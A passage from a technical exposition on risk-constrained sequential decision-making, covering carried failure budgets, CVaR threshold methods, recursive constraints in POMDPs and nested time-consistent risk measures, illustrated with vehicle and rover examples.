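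When the next states differ in more than survival, the planner decides how to divide the risk budget among them, and the budget can rise as well as fall. On the trip over the mountain pass, a vehicle that minimises expected cost under a 5% bound follows the bold policy, which takes the pass even on ice. This policy needs a budget of 40% at the icy fork and 0% at the dry one, which averages 4%. The planner can assign the remaining percentage point to either fork. With a 40% budget at the icy fork, the vehicle keeps to its plan, whereas a fresh 5% bound there would make it switch to the valley road.

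The executed policy meets the original bound however often the agent re-plans. At the last step there is nothing left to re-plan, so the agent's failure probability is within its budget. If the failure probability is within budget in every possible next state, the inequality above implies that it is also within budget in the current state. By backward induction, this holds from the start. Re-planning also does not lower expected reward as long as each budget is at least the conditional risk of the old plan, because the rest of that plan then remains admissible and the agent will replace it only with one that is at least as good.

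A planner that randomizes must update its risk budget after its own coin tosses, as it does after any other event. With 1.04% left after leg 1, it can drive fast on leg 2 with probability 26%, because 0.26 × 4% = 1.04%. The budget then becomes 4% if the toss gives "fast" and 0 if it gives "slow". If the vehicle instead kept its 1.04% after "slow" and tossed again on each later leg until it had driven fast once more, the crash probability for the whole trip would be 7.6%, because a vehicle that survived leg 1 would drive fast a second time with probability 93%.

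To find the best division, the planner chooses budgets and actions together. If V_t(s, δ) is the highest expected reward from state s at time t under budget δ, then

V_t(s, δ) = max over a and δ_s′ of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′, δ_s′) ], subject to Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) δ_s′ ≤ δ,

with a value of minus infinity where no plan meets the budget. This is ordinary dynamic programming on pairs of a state and a budget. It is exact for deterministic plans because the planner picks both the budgets and the later actions to maximise the same reward, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

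An exact equation can still be hard to solve. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019) prove in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that finding the best deterministic plan under a failure bound is NP-hard even with two steps and a fully visible state, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from the knapsack problem. Suppose the first step may take the vehicle to any of many towns, and in each town a fast road adds some expected reward and uses up some of δ. The planner has to choose in which towns to take the fast road so that the total reward is as high as possible and the total risk stays within δ. For horizons of constant length, they give an algorithm that gets as close to the best reward as the user wants, in time polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the permitted error. A simpler approach is to store budgets on a grid and round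 each one down, which keeps the guarantee but gives up some reward.

### CVaR: a threshold and the cost so far

CVaR depends on the worst ε share of all episodes, and an agent partway through one episode cannot tell from its state alone whether it belongs to that share. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which its authors published in 2000, gets around this:

CVaR_ε(C) = min over w of { w + (1/ε) E[(C − w)⁺] },

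where (x)⁺ is the larger of x and 0. The number w is a threshold on the total cost C, and the expectation is the average excess over it. Raising w by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes P(C > w)/ε times that amount off the second, so it lowers the total as long as P(C > w) is greater than ε. The minimum is therefore at the VaR. For the bold policy on the mountain pass at ε = 5%, w = 40 gives 40 + (0.04 × 160)/0.05 = 168, the CVaR found earlier, while w = 10 gives 198 and w = 200 gives 200.

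For a fixed w, the formula contains only an expected value, which dynamic programming can handle once the agent knows its cost so far. The search for a policy and the search for w are both minimisations, so they can change places:

min over π of CVaR_ε(C) = min over w of { w + (1/ε) min over π of E[(C − w)⁺] }.

Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011) bases an algorithm on this. The algorithm fixes a threshold w, adds the cost so far to the state, and runs ordinary dynamic programming with a single cost of (C − w)⁺ at the end of the episode. It then searches over thresholds for the lowest total. If the number of outcomes is finite, the search only has to cover the possible total costs, since the VaR of any policy is one of them.

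A vehicle drives to a town and then on to its destination, minimising the CVaR of its total cost at a tail fraction of 40%. The first leg costs 0 if the road is clear and 40 if there is a jam, each with probability 0.5. In the town, the vehicle chooses between a toll road that costs 35 and a back road that costs 60 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The possible total costs are 0, 35, 40, 60, 75 and 100. For each threshold w, the table shows the lowest expected excess the vehicle can achieve from the town and the road that achieves it. The last column is w plus 1/0.4 times the average of the excesses after a clear road and after a jam.

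| Threshold w | After a clear first leg | After a jam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 (back road) | 52 (back road) | 80 |
| 35 | 0 (toll road) | 17 (back road) | 56.25 |
| 40 | 0 (toll road) | 12 (back road) | 55 |
| 60 | 0 (either) | 8 (back road) | 70 |
| 75 | 0 (either) | 0 (toll road) | 75 |
| 100 | 0 (either) | 0 (either) | 100 |

The best threshold is 40, and the best policy is to pay the toll after a clear first leg and take the back road after a jam. A direct calculation gives the same CVaR of 55, the average of the worst 40% of outcomes, which consist of 10% at a total cost of 100 and 30% at 40.

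The vehicle gambles after a bad start and plays safe after a good one because only cost above the threshold counts. After a jam, its cost has already reached the threshold, so it minimises expected cost and takes the back road, which has an expected cost of 12 compared with 35 for the toll road. After a clear leg, it has 40 left before any cost counts, so it takes the toll road, which stays within that amount, while the back road could cost 60.

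A vehicle that recalculates the 40% CVaR from scratch in the town gets 30 for the back road and 35 for the toll road, whatever happened on the first leg. It therefore always takes the back road, which raises the CVaR of the whole trip to 60. A vehicle that carries its threshold and its cost so far keeps to its original plan. It can store just the difference between the two, which is 40 after a clear leg and 0 after a jam, and a single backward pass of dynamic programming then solves the problem for every starting threshold.

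The same formula handles CVaR as a constraint. A policy meets a cap of c if, for some w,

E[(C − w)⁺] ≤ ε (c − w).

This is a bound on an expected value, so the planner can divide it among the next states as it divides a failure bound. With a cap of 55 and a threshold of 40, the expected excess may be at most 0.4 × 15 = 6. The plan assigns a budget of 0 to the clear branch and 12 to the jam branch, which average to 6. After a clear leg, the back road has an expected excess of 4, which exceeds the budget of 0, so the planner can't take it.

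The agent must now carry both the remainder of its threshold and its budget of expected excess. With an infinite horizon, the number of possible total costs is usually infinite, so searching through all of them is impossible. For that case, Uğurlu (2015), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, fixes the global variable in advance with a heuristic and proves that optimal policies exist on a suitably aggregated state.

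CVaR itself remains time inconsistent, but an agent with the memory keeps its plan when it re-plans. In the town, the vehicle minimises its expected excess over 40, and the rest of its plan is still the best way to do that. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), a paper on learning with weighted mixtures of CVaRs, gives another reason to distinguish consistent policies from consistent preferences, because consistent preferences imply a consistent policy only if the optimal policy is unique.

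### Carrying the tail fraction instead

The cost so far has no natural upper limit and depends on the units of the problem. Pflug and Pichler found a decomposition of CVaR that replaces it with a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy,

CVaR_ε(C) = max over ε_s of Σ_s P(s) (ε_s/ε) CVaR_{ε_s}(C | s), subject to Σ_s P(s) ε_s = ε.

Each ε_s is the share of outcomes from state s that belong to the worst ε of all outcomes. In the town example, the worst 40% includes none of the outcomes after a clear leg and 80% of the outcomes after a jam. These two shares average to 40%, so the constraint has the same form as the budget rule for failures.

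*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) used the decomposition to plan. Its value function depends on the state and the current tail fraction. At each step, the planner chooses the action with the lowest cost, assuming that an opponent will divide the tail among the next states in the worst way. The method computes policies for all tail fractions and starting states in a single run. Since the fractions lie between 0 and 1, it can handle them with a grid and linear interpolation. The paper claimed that the method finds the optimal policy, derived error bounds and tested it on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. Several later algorithms and work on motion planning for automated vehicles adopted the method.

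Hau and colleagues showed that the claim of optimality is false, however fine the grid. Their example uses rewards, which are subtracted from 100 here to give costs. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the CVaR is the average cost over the worst 50% of outcomes. State 2 costs 90. In state 1 the agent can accept a sure cost of 100 or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. With the sure cost, the worst half is state 1, and the CVaR is 100. With the gamble, the worst half consists of 20% at 150 and 30% at 90, and the CVaR is 114. No policy does better than 100, but the method returns 96.

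The error comes from the order of the choices. In the true problem, the agent fixes its policy and the opponent then divides the tail. In the method, the opponent divides the tail first, and the agent picks the best action for that division. If the opponent puts the whole tail in state 1, the agent counts all outcomes of the gamble equally and takes it, at an average cost of 60. If the opponent puts only 40% of state 1 in the tail, the gamble would cost 150, so the agent takes the sure cost of 100, and the total is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94. The opponent's best division puts 60% of state 1 in the tail, which gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. A real agent must use the same action in state 1 whatever the division, so it can never reach 96. The threshold algorithm avoids this error. With w = 100, it gives a total of 100 and picks the sure cost.

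The failure bound avoids this problem because the planner divides the budget and picks the actions with the same aim. In the decomposition of CVaR, an opponent with the opposite aim divides the tail, so changing the order of the choices changes the result. Hau and colleagues attribute the difference between CVaR and VaR to the same cause, and prove that carrying a risk level gives the optimal policy for VaR. A cap of m on VaR at level ε is a failure bound with δ = ε, where failure means a total cost above m.

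The method can choose the wrong action as well as compute the wrong value. In a second example, rewards replace costs and CVaR averages the lowest half of them. The method returns a value of 100 and picks one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0, although a third action would achieve 50. Hau and colleagues show that this loss has no upper limit. They also confirm that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the tail fraction, which may be why the error went unnoticed.

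Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* when the method's value is wrong. The method's policy chooses each action based on the current tail fraction. Its value is correct only if every history can be given a fraction so that the fractions match the true worst outcomes, average correctly at every step, and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. In the second example of Hau and colleagues, the method keeps the fraction at 50% in state 1 and chooses the action for 50%. But with this action, the worst half of all outcomes lies entirely in state 1, so the true fraction there is 100%, and the policy chooses a different action at 100%.

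Godbout and Durand use the same example to show that no single policy based on state and tail fraction can be optimal for every starting fraction. An agent following the best policy for a starting fraction of 25%, 50% or 75% always arrives in state 1 with a fraction of 50%, but the best action there is different in each case. They recommend training a policy for one chosen starting fraction. They still see practical value in a state variable with a bounded range. They leave open whether, for a single starting fraction, every policy has a version that the method evaluates correctly.

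This also limits the simpler idea of planning by thresholds at the start and then telling the re-planning agent which tail fraction to use in each state. Godin's 2016 work also uses a varying tail fraction. The idea works in the town example. At 0% the vehicle looks only at the worst case and pays the toll, and at 80% the back road has a CVaR of 15 against 35 for the toll road. It fails in the first example of Hau and colleagues, because the optimal plan puts all of state 1 in the tail, and an agent that re-plans there with a tail fraction of 100% takes the gamble.

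A designer who still wants to use the method can check its result by simulating the policy it returns and comparing the policy's CVaR with the value the method returns. Apart from grid error, that value is never above the lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve, and the policy's CVaR is never below that minimum. The policy's CVaR therefore exceeds the minimum by at most the difference between the two figures, and if they are equal, the policy is optimal.

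### Learning with the larger state

Learning algorithms need the same memory as planners. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) study a neural network that trades assets to offset the payoff of a financial derivative. Its state includes the profit and loss so far, because two price paths can lead to the same holdings and current prices but different amounts spent on those holdings. They show that a static CVaR objective requires this variable, while the mean and the entropic risk measure do not.

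Their algorithm learns the whole distribution of the final profit and loss, then applies the risk measure by weighting the distribution's quantiles. This reduces retraining when the tail fraction changes. To improve the policy, they use a technique related to the threshold. They replace the risk objective with an expected utility that bounds it from below and has the same gradient at the current policy, so each update is an ordinary risk-neutral problem. In their experiments, direct policy search came within 2% of reference solutions from dynamic programming. A single learned distribution could also support planning for risk measures chosen after training, though each measure still led to its own hedge.

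### What the memory costs

The most visible drawback is a larger state space. If a planner stores a failure budget in steps of 0.1 percentage points up to 5%, each state becomes 51 states, and the planner must also find the best division of the budget at every step. Tracking a running cost is worse because its range grows with episode length, and Godbout and Durand report that many researchers consider threshold methods inefficient for this reason. In a learned policy, the extra variable is only one more input, but the training data must cover its whole range, including budgets the agent rarely has.

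The guarantee then depends on a record of the remaining budget. If a software restart in the middle of the ten-leg trip resets the budget to 5%, the vehicle will drive a second fast leg, just as if it had re-planned with a fresh bound. The same thing happens if the agent can declare one episode over and begin another. The record therefore has to survive restarts and handovers, and something other than the planner should decide when an episode begins.

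Even a complete log may give the wrong remaining budget, because the update uses the model's probabilities. If the true crash risk on a fast leg is 6% instead of 4%, the first leg alone exceeds the vehicle's bound, but the log still shows 1.04% remaining. Surviving the leg does not reveal the error, since the vehicle would survive it 94% of the time.

Khonji and colleagues point out that the actions with the highest reward may use up the whole risk budget before the episode ends, leaving no admissible plan for the remaining steps. They suggest that the agent can then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as floating to the surface in the case of an underwater glider. If no such manoeuvre exists, the designer has to decide in advance what the agent should do.

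A plan that is best from the start may also look poor to someone who judges it later, such as a risk manager who takes over halfway through. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained one network to minimise the static CVaR of hedging an option on a basket of assets over a year, and another with a time-consistent measure. The static policy better limited the risk at maturity, as measured from the start. But its hedging risk increased as the time to maturity shortened, while the other policy's risk fell steadily and was lower over shorter horizons.

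The most serious safety problem is that a carried budget can permit large risks on unlikely branches, because it preserves whatever risks the first plan accepted there. In the lottery, a loser who saves uses 18 of the 30 percentage points, and the remaining 12 belong to the 10% chance of winning. The winner's budget would therefore be 120%, which is no limit. The rover with the "rocky" reading has a damage budget of 8 instead of 5, and under the correct update it drives into the rocks. A passenger who boards the delivery vehicle at the icy fork faces a 40% chance of a crash on a trip with a 5% specification, and the log will contain no violation.

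## Imposing the bound at every step

To protect the passenger who boards the vehicle at the icy fork, the designer needs a stronger guarantee than a carried budget provides. Under a recursive constraint, low risk on one branch cannot offset high risk on another. This reduces reward, and in some problems no policy can meet the constraint.

### An allowance for every history

Ho and colleagues add such a constraint to the partially observable MDP and call the result a recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP). Let c be the original bound on expected cost, γ the discount factor, h_t the history up to time t, and b_t the agent's belief, meaning its probabilities for the possible states. W(h_t) is the cost so far. It adds up the discounted expected cost of each past action, computed from the belief the agent held when it acted. V(b_t) is the expected discounted cost to come under the policy. At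 every reachable history, the policy must satisfy

W(h_t) + γ^t V(b_t) ≤ c.

Solving for V gives an allowance d that the agent can update as it goes:

V(b_t) ≤ d(h_t), with d(h_0) = c and d(h_{t+1}) = (d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ.

C(b_t, a_t) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief. The agent subtracts it from the current bound and divides the result by γ, because a later cost counts for less when measured from the start.

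The allowance after an action is the same whatever the agent observes next, whereas a carried budget can differ between branches. The rover in the cave therefore has an allowance of 5 after either reading, and it may enter tunnel A only after a "clear" reading. The best admissible plan is to choose tunnel B from the start.

The new constraint implies the old one. If V(b_{t+1}) ≤ d(h_{t+1}) at every next history, then

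V(b_t) = C(b_t, a_t) + γ E[V(b_{t+1})] ≤ C(b_t, a_t) + γ d(h_{t+1}) = d(h_t).

An agent that re-plans under its current allowance therefore still meets the original bound from the start.

To use the constraint to bound the probability of failure, the designer sets the cost of each action to the probability that it causes a crash. After a fast first leg on the ten-leg trip, the allowance falls from 5% to 1%, and the vehicle drives slowly afterward. At the icy fork, the pass has an expected cost of 40% against an allowance of 5%, so the vehicle takes the valley road. Its expected total cost rises from 19.4 to 21, and the passenger who boards at the fork faces no risk of a crash. Charging a cost of 1 on arrival in the crashed state instead would not work, because any history that ends in a visible crash would then have a cost so far of 1, above the 5% limit, and the constraint would rule out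 every policy with any chance of a crash.

### What the constraint restores

An ordinary constrained POMDP may need a randomized policy, because mixing a risky plan with a safe one can satisfy a bound on average risk. A recursive constraint also applies after the random choice, so every action that might be selected must be admissible. The agent then loses nothing by always taking the one with the highest reward. Ho and colleagues repeat this argument at every history to prove that if an admissible policy exists, some deterministic policy is optimal.

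They also prove that Bellman's principle of optimality holds again if the state consists of both the belief and the allowance. Both are needed because an agent can hold the same belief with different allowances.

Repeated Bellman updates converge to the best reward only if the starting values already identify the pairs from which no admissible policy exists. The planner therefore has to find these pairs before it can optimise reward.

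ARCS, the algorithm of Ho and colleagues, first computes a policy that minimises cost. It then grows a tree of histories, each with its belief and allowance, and uses the cost-minimising policy beyond the leaves. It accepts a leaf only if this policy is guaranteed to stay within the allowance forever. One sufficient condition is that C_max / (1 − γ) ≤ d, where C_max is the largest cost the policy can incur in one step and d is the leaf's allowance. Suppose C_max is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The discounted cost could then reach 2, so a policy with an allowance of 1 is guaranteed to stay within it for only 13 steps, even if its true cost would stay well below 1. ARCS then has to search deeper, and on some problems it never terminates. If it terminates, the policy is admissible and its reward is within a chosen error of the best.

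### The benchmarks

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with solvers for ordinary constrained POMDPs. One of these, CGCP, computes a near-optimal policy under a bound that applies only at the start. A second version of CGCP re-solves the problem at every step, using the current belief and allowance. Each solver had 300 seconds to plan, and the re-planning version had 300 seconds for every action. The researchers simulated the re-planning version 100 times and each of the other policies 1,000 times, with at most 20 steps per simulation.

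The problems include the simplified cave, Tiger, RockSample and Tunnels. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger, and the agent can listen, at a cost of 1 each time, before it opens a door. In RockSample, a rover chooses which rocks to sample, and the two numbers after the name give the grid size and the number of rocks. Tunnels is a larger cave with three tunnels, and the one with the highest reward has an 80% chance of being rocky.

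A trial counts as a violation if the allowance falls below zero, meaning the expected cost of the actions taken has exceeded the bound. Actual damage does not affect the count. A rover that enters tunnel A after a "clear" reading and hits rocks suffers 10 units of damage but does not violate the constraint, because its expected damage was 2. Counting violations this way applies a stricter constraint to CGCP than the one it was built to meet.

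| Problem (bound) | CGCP: reward, violations | CGCP with re-planning: reward, violations | ARCS: reward, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 12.00, 51% | 6.12, 0% | 10.00, 0% |
| Tiger (3) | −1.69, 75% | −2.98, 14% | −5.75, 0% |
| RockSample 4,4 (1) | 10.43, 51% | 1.68, 78% | 6.52, 0% |
| RockSample 5,7 (1) | 11.98, 41% | 9.64, 18% | 11.77, 0% |
| RockSample 7,8 (1) | 10.78, 36% | 11.17, 20% | 6.61, 0% |
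| Tunnels (1) | 1.61, 50% | 1.22, 31% | 1.03, 0% |

Re-planning removes the violations only in the simplified cave. In the other problems, each new plan meets the current allowance only on average over the agent's possible next observations, so it can again exceed the allowance by a large amount on one branch by staying below it on another. In two of the RockSample problems, re-planning has a lower reward and more violations than ARCS.

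The 78% figure is doubtful. If 78% of trials violated the bound of 1, the mean cost should be above 0.78, because costs cannot be negative. The reported mean is 0.72. With only 100 trials, chance could explain a gap of this size.

Except on Tiger, where rewards are negative, ARCS earns 2% to 39% less reward than CGCP. The constraint does not explain the whole gap, because ARCS also searches less efficiently. When Ho and colleagues raised the bound to 1,000, so that it no longer mattered, ARCS earned a reward of 14.9 on RockSample 5,7 in 300 seconds, while a solver for unconstrained problems earned 23.9. On a RockSample problem with about 248,000 states, both ARCS and CGCP produced a policy that drives straight to the exit without touching a rock.

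### A threshold that restarts

The allowance in an RC-POMDP shrinks as the agent takes risks. A designer may instead want the limit to depend only on the agent's current state, so that a robot entering a narrow passage near people faces the same limit as one that starts there. Gan and Mandal (2026) study this kind of constraint in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. At every reachable history, the expected discounted future cost must be at most θ(s), where s is the current state.

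Even in a fully observable MDP, the best policy may then need to remember the past. In their example, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. There, one action earns 1 and costs 1, and the other does nothing. The threshold is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two. A policy that looks only at the current state can never take the rewarding action, because it would also take it after state 1 and exceed that state's threshold. A policy that remembers the start can take it only after state 2, earning a reward in half of all episodes.

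Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but that the problem becomes tractable when policies can use memory. For each state, their algorithm keeps a set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy might achieve from that state. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes every pair that breaks the threshold or that no choice of actions can build from pairs still in the sets of the next states. For a fixed discount factor, it finds in polynomial time a policy whose reward is within a chosen error of the best and whose cost exceeds each threshold by at most a chosen tolerance. If the set for the initial state becomes empty, no policy meets the constraint exactly. The computation grows exponentially with the number of separate costs, and the published demonstration has only four states.

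A threshold that restarts does not by itself protect against re-planning. On the ten-leg trip with a 5% threshold in every state, a vehicle that solves the problem again after each leg drives fast all the way, like the naive planner. Gan and Mandal's method avoids this because the agent does not solve the problem again. The agent keeps a target reward and a target cost, and after each step it replaces them with the pair its plan assigned to the new state. On the ten-leg trip, the target cost after leg 1 is 0.

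### Bounding the failure probability from every state

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and keeps the failure probability within a bound from every state. They find that a simple learning algorithm may never settle on one.

In their example, the agent stands between a failure state and a goal, and every step gives a reward of -1. It can move left, towards the failure state, or right. The failure probability is bounded at a deliberately loose 85%. Always moving left earns a higher reward because the episode ends sooner, but it fails with probability 89%, compared with 59% for always moving right. An agent that currently moves right evaluates a single move to the left, followed by moves to the right, and finds a failure probability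 of 82%. This is within the bound, so it switches to moving left. At the next evaluation the probability is 89%, so it switches back, and this repeats forever. The error is to evaluate one move as if later moves will stay the same, although the new rule will also apply at every later visit.

Lee and colleagues' remedy imposes the constraint over longer and longer horizons. The planner first removes actions whose probability of failure within one step exceeds the bound. It then computes the probability of failure within two steps under the resulting policy, removes further actions, and continues up to N steps. In the example, moving left passes at horizons of up to four steps, where its failure probability is at most 84.7%, but the planner removes it at five steps, where the probability is 87.8%. Since the set of actions is finite and removed actions are never restored, the process must settle.

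The probabilities are usually overestimates, so the method can exclude safe actions. Lee and colleagues tested it on a small grid with a cliff. For a wide range of bounds around 80%, simple value iteration classified policies as safe when they exceeded the bound, while their method produced no such violations. This is one small example with a known model, and they left learning without a model to later work.

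Probabilistic temporal logic gives a compact way to write such a requirement. In the logic PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), it is

P≥1 [ G ( ¬fail → P≤δ [ F≤k fail ] ) ].

F≤k fail means that a failure happens within k steps, and P≤δ requires this to have probability at most δ. G means "at all times", and the outer P≥1 requires the statement to hold with probability one. The formula therefore requires that, from every state the agent can reach without having failed, the probability of failure within k steps is at most δ. The condition "¬fail →" is necessary because the failure probability is 1 once the agent has failed, so without the condition the formula would forbid any chance of failure. For a fixed policy in a finite model, a program can check the formula by computing the k-step failure probability of every state and checking that it is at most δ in each reachable state where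 the agent hasn't failed. If the policy uses memory, the memory has to be part of the state.

A rolling bound of this kind does not keep the failure probability of the whole episode within δ. Suppose δ is 5% and k is 10. An episode of 200 steps contains 20 consecutive ten-step windows, each with a risk of up to 5%, so the total risk can reach 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. Over 1,000 steps it can reach 99.4%. To keep the risk of a 200-step episode within 5%, the designer would have to lower the bound for each window to about 0.26%.

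Re-planning can break even the rolling bound. With k = 2 and δ = 5% on the ten-leg trip, the best plan is to drive fast on every other leg, so that any two consecutive legs have a risk of 4%. After leg 1, a vehicle that re-plans no longer counts that leg, so it can drive fast on leg 2 and slowly on leg 3. If it re-plans after each leg, it drives fast every time, and two consecutive legs have a risk of 7.84%. Only a one-step bound avoids this, because the agent then carries out the whole period it checked before re-planning.

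### Hard limits on every path

The strictest form removes averages altogether. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that the accumulated cost never exceed a budget B at any time:

P( c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every k ) = 1.

In their example, a car's fuel use must stay within the tank's capacity at every point of the route, not just on average, and a refuelling stop counts as a negative cost. This differs from the sample-path constraint that Haviv recommended, which limits a long-run average and so does not restrict an episode that ends.

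An optimal policy has to depend on the cost so far. McMahan and Zhu add this cost to the state and then remove every action that could push the total over the budget. This leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem, in which a deterministic policy is optimal. The agent can re-plan at any time because it can work out the remaining budget from the state.

The effect of the limit is discontinuous, so a tank that is slightly too small can rule out the best route and force a much longer one. The problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for when costs have few digits or a small overrun is acceptable.

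Hard limits suit resources such as fuel better than they suit risk. A rover with a hard limit of 5 on damage could not enter tunnel A even after a "clear" reading, because a 20% chance of rocks remains. For a crash, a hard limit means that the allowed probability of failure is zero, so the vehicle would drive all ten legs slowly. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits too conservative when the agent cannot see the state, and describe their own constraint as a compromise between worst-case limits and a bound on the average.

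### When no admissible action is left

A recursive constraint can be impossible to meet even when the risk of the whole episode is tiny. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of meeting black ice, on which even the most careful driving has a 10% risk of a crash. The total risk is 0.1%, far below a 5% bound. But once on the ice, the vehicle violates the constraint however it drives, so if every route can lead to ice, no policy is admissible.

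If an admissible policy exists and the model is correct, the agent never runs out of admissible actions while it follows that policy. A real agent can still run out because the model is wrong or incomplete, or because the planner had to stop early. According to McMahan and Zhu, taking one permitted step at a time can't lead to a dead end if every state offers an action with no cost. A vehicle that can always park safely meets this condition, but an aircraft does not.

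Otherwise, the agent needs a fallback. Ho and colleagues' agent takes the action with the lowest expected cost, and the planner records that the history has no guarantee. Lee and colleagues use the action with the lowest failure probability. Both rules look beyond the next step, as a good fallback must. For example, stopping in the middle of a motorway may be the safest action for the next second but one of the most dangerous for the next ten minutes.

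The two methods differ in how the planner treats such states in advance. Ho and colleagues assign them an infinite cost, so the agent avoids any action that might lead there. Lee and colleagues count only the probability of failure under the fallback, so their rule still works in the black-ice example, where the risk from the start is 0.1%. But it lets a vehicle choose a mountain road where it has a 10% chance of meeting ice and then a 40% risk of a crash whatever it does, because the total risk is 4%. Under their rule, the constraint therefore holds only in states where the agent can still meet it.

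The designer also has to decide when the fallback ends. If the allowance is positive but smaller than the expected future cost, a favourable observation may make an action admissible again, and the agent can resume normal planning. A negative allowance can't recover during the episode, because costs are never negative and dividing by γ only makes it more negative. The agent would then minimise cost until the episode ends, which may suit a short trip but would be wasteful for a rover on a mission of several years. An operator can issue a new allowance, but should treat it as a new constraint and record the old one as broken.

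## Building a nested risk measure and planning with it

Carrying a budget and imposing a recursive constraint both keep the original risk measure. A third fix replaces that measure, which is applied once to the total cost, with a nested one built from one-step measures. An agent that minimises a nested measure has no reason to change its plan later and needs no memory beyond its state, but an agent that must keep the measure below a limit still needs to carry a threshold.

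### The composition formula

Let Z_t be the cost at stage t and N the last stage. A one-step risk measure σ_t takes a cost that becomes known at stage t+1 and returns one number for each node of stage t. It could be the CVaR over the next states, for example. The nested measure is

ρ_t(Z_t, …, Z_N) = Z_t + σ_t( Z_{t+1} + σ_{t+1}( Z_{t+2} + … + σ_{N−1}(Z_N) … ) ).

The nested risk measure is ρ_t = Z_t + σ_t(ρ_{t+1}). If every σ_t is an expected value, the formula gives the expected total cost. With most other one-step measures, the result differs from applying the same measure once to the total cost.

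On the windy road, the one-step measure gives 60 after a first gust from either side. Because both nodes have the value 60, the nested risk at the start is also 60 instead of 48. This exceeds the toll of 50, so the vehicle pays the toll before it sets out.

The coin-toss trip's risk moves in the other direction, from a static CVaR of 72 to a nested value of 60. With a one-step CVaR at a tail fraction of 50%, the ferry and the rough track both have a risk of 60 after the toss, so the risk before the toss is also 60. Under a cap of 70 on the nested measure, the vehicle accepts whichever option the coin assigns, at an expected cost of 45, and has no reason to reconsider afterwards. But the trip's static CVaR is still 72, so this plan does not meet the requirements of a designer who needs that figure to stay below 70.

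### Why every consistent measure has this form

Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that a time-consistent risk measure must be nested if it meets three conditions, which Ruszczyński and Zhang list in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2025). Normalization means that a stream of zero costs has zero risk. Monotonicity means that if one stream costs no more than another at every stage and in every outcome, it has no more risk. Translation means that the current cost, which the agent already knows, adds to the risk one for one.

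A nested measure is time consistent. Suppose two streams have the same cost at stage t, and the first is no riskier than the second at every node of stage t+1. The formula applies the monotone map σ_t to these later risks and adds the same current cost to both, so the first stream is also no riskier at stage t. Repeating the step extends this to all earlier stages.

For the converse, take any time-consistent measure that meets the three conditions, and any stream of costs. Let Y be the risk of everything from stage t+1 on, which is one number for each node of that stage. Compare the stream with a simpler one that has the same cost at stage t, the amount Y at stage t+1 and nothing afterwards. By translation and normalization, the simpler stream has a risk of exactly Y at stage t+1, so the two streams tie at every node. Time consistency, applied in both directions, then requires them to tie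 at stage t as well. The risk at stage t therefore depends on the future only through Y, and the rule that converts Y into today's risk is the one-step measure:

σ_t(Y) = ρ_t(0, Y, 0, …, 0).

Applying the same argument to Y at the next stage, and so on to the end, gives the whole formula.

CVaR recomputed on the remaining cost at each node meets all three conditions but fails this test. On the coin-toss trip, the later risks are 60 and 60, and the risk at the start is 72. A sure cost of 60 has the same later risks, but its risk at the start is 60. The risk at the start therefore can't be calculated from the later risks alone.

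The argument does not require the one-step measures to be coherent. The entropic risk measure, the logarithm of the expected exponential of the cost, scaled by a risk-aversion parameter, is time consistent but not positively homogeneous, and so not coherent. Chow and Pavone also assume coherence because it gives them the worst-case form their algorithms use.

### Markov risk measures and the Bellman equation

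The theorem allows σ_t to differ from one history to the next, even between histories that end in the same state. A common one-step measure, the mean–semideviation, shows what this can mean:

σ(C) = E[C] + κ E[(C − E[C])⁺], with κ between 0 and 1.

The mean-semideviation risk measure adds to the expected cost a penalty, weighted by κ, for the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean. Chow and Pavone note that κ could depend on the entire history so far. The planner would then have to compute a separate value for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

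A Markov risk measure rules this out. Its one-step measures depend only on the current state, the probabilities of the next states under the chosen action, and the values of those next states. The risk of the remaining costs is then a function of the current state, and the planner can use dynamic programming:

V_t(x) = min over a of [ c_t(x, a) + σ_t( x, P(· | x, a), V_{t+1} ) ], with V_N(x) = c_N(x).

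This is the usual Bellman equation with the one-step measure in place of the expected value. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that some optimal policy depends only on the stage and the state. The planner does not need to add the cost so far to the state, as the threshold method for static CVaR does. Each update takes slightly more work, since for a one-step CVaR the planner has to sort the next states by value and average the worst ones. A designer who wants the vehicle to be more careful after damage can add the damage to the state, which enlarges the state space.

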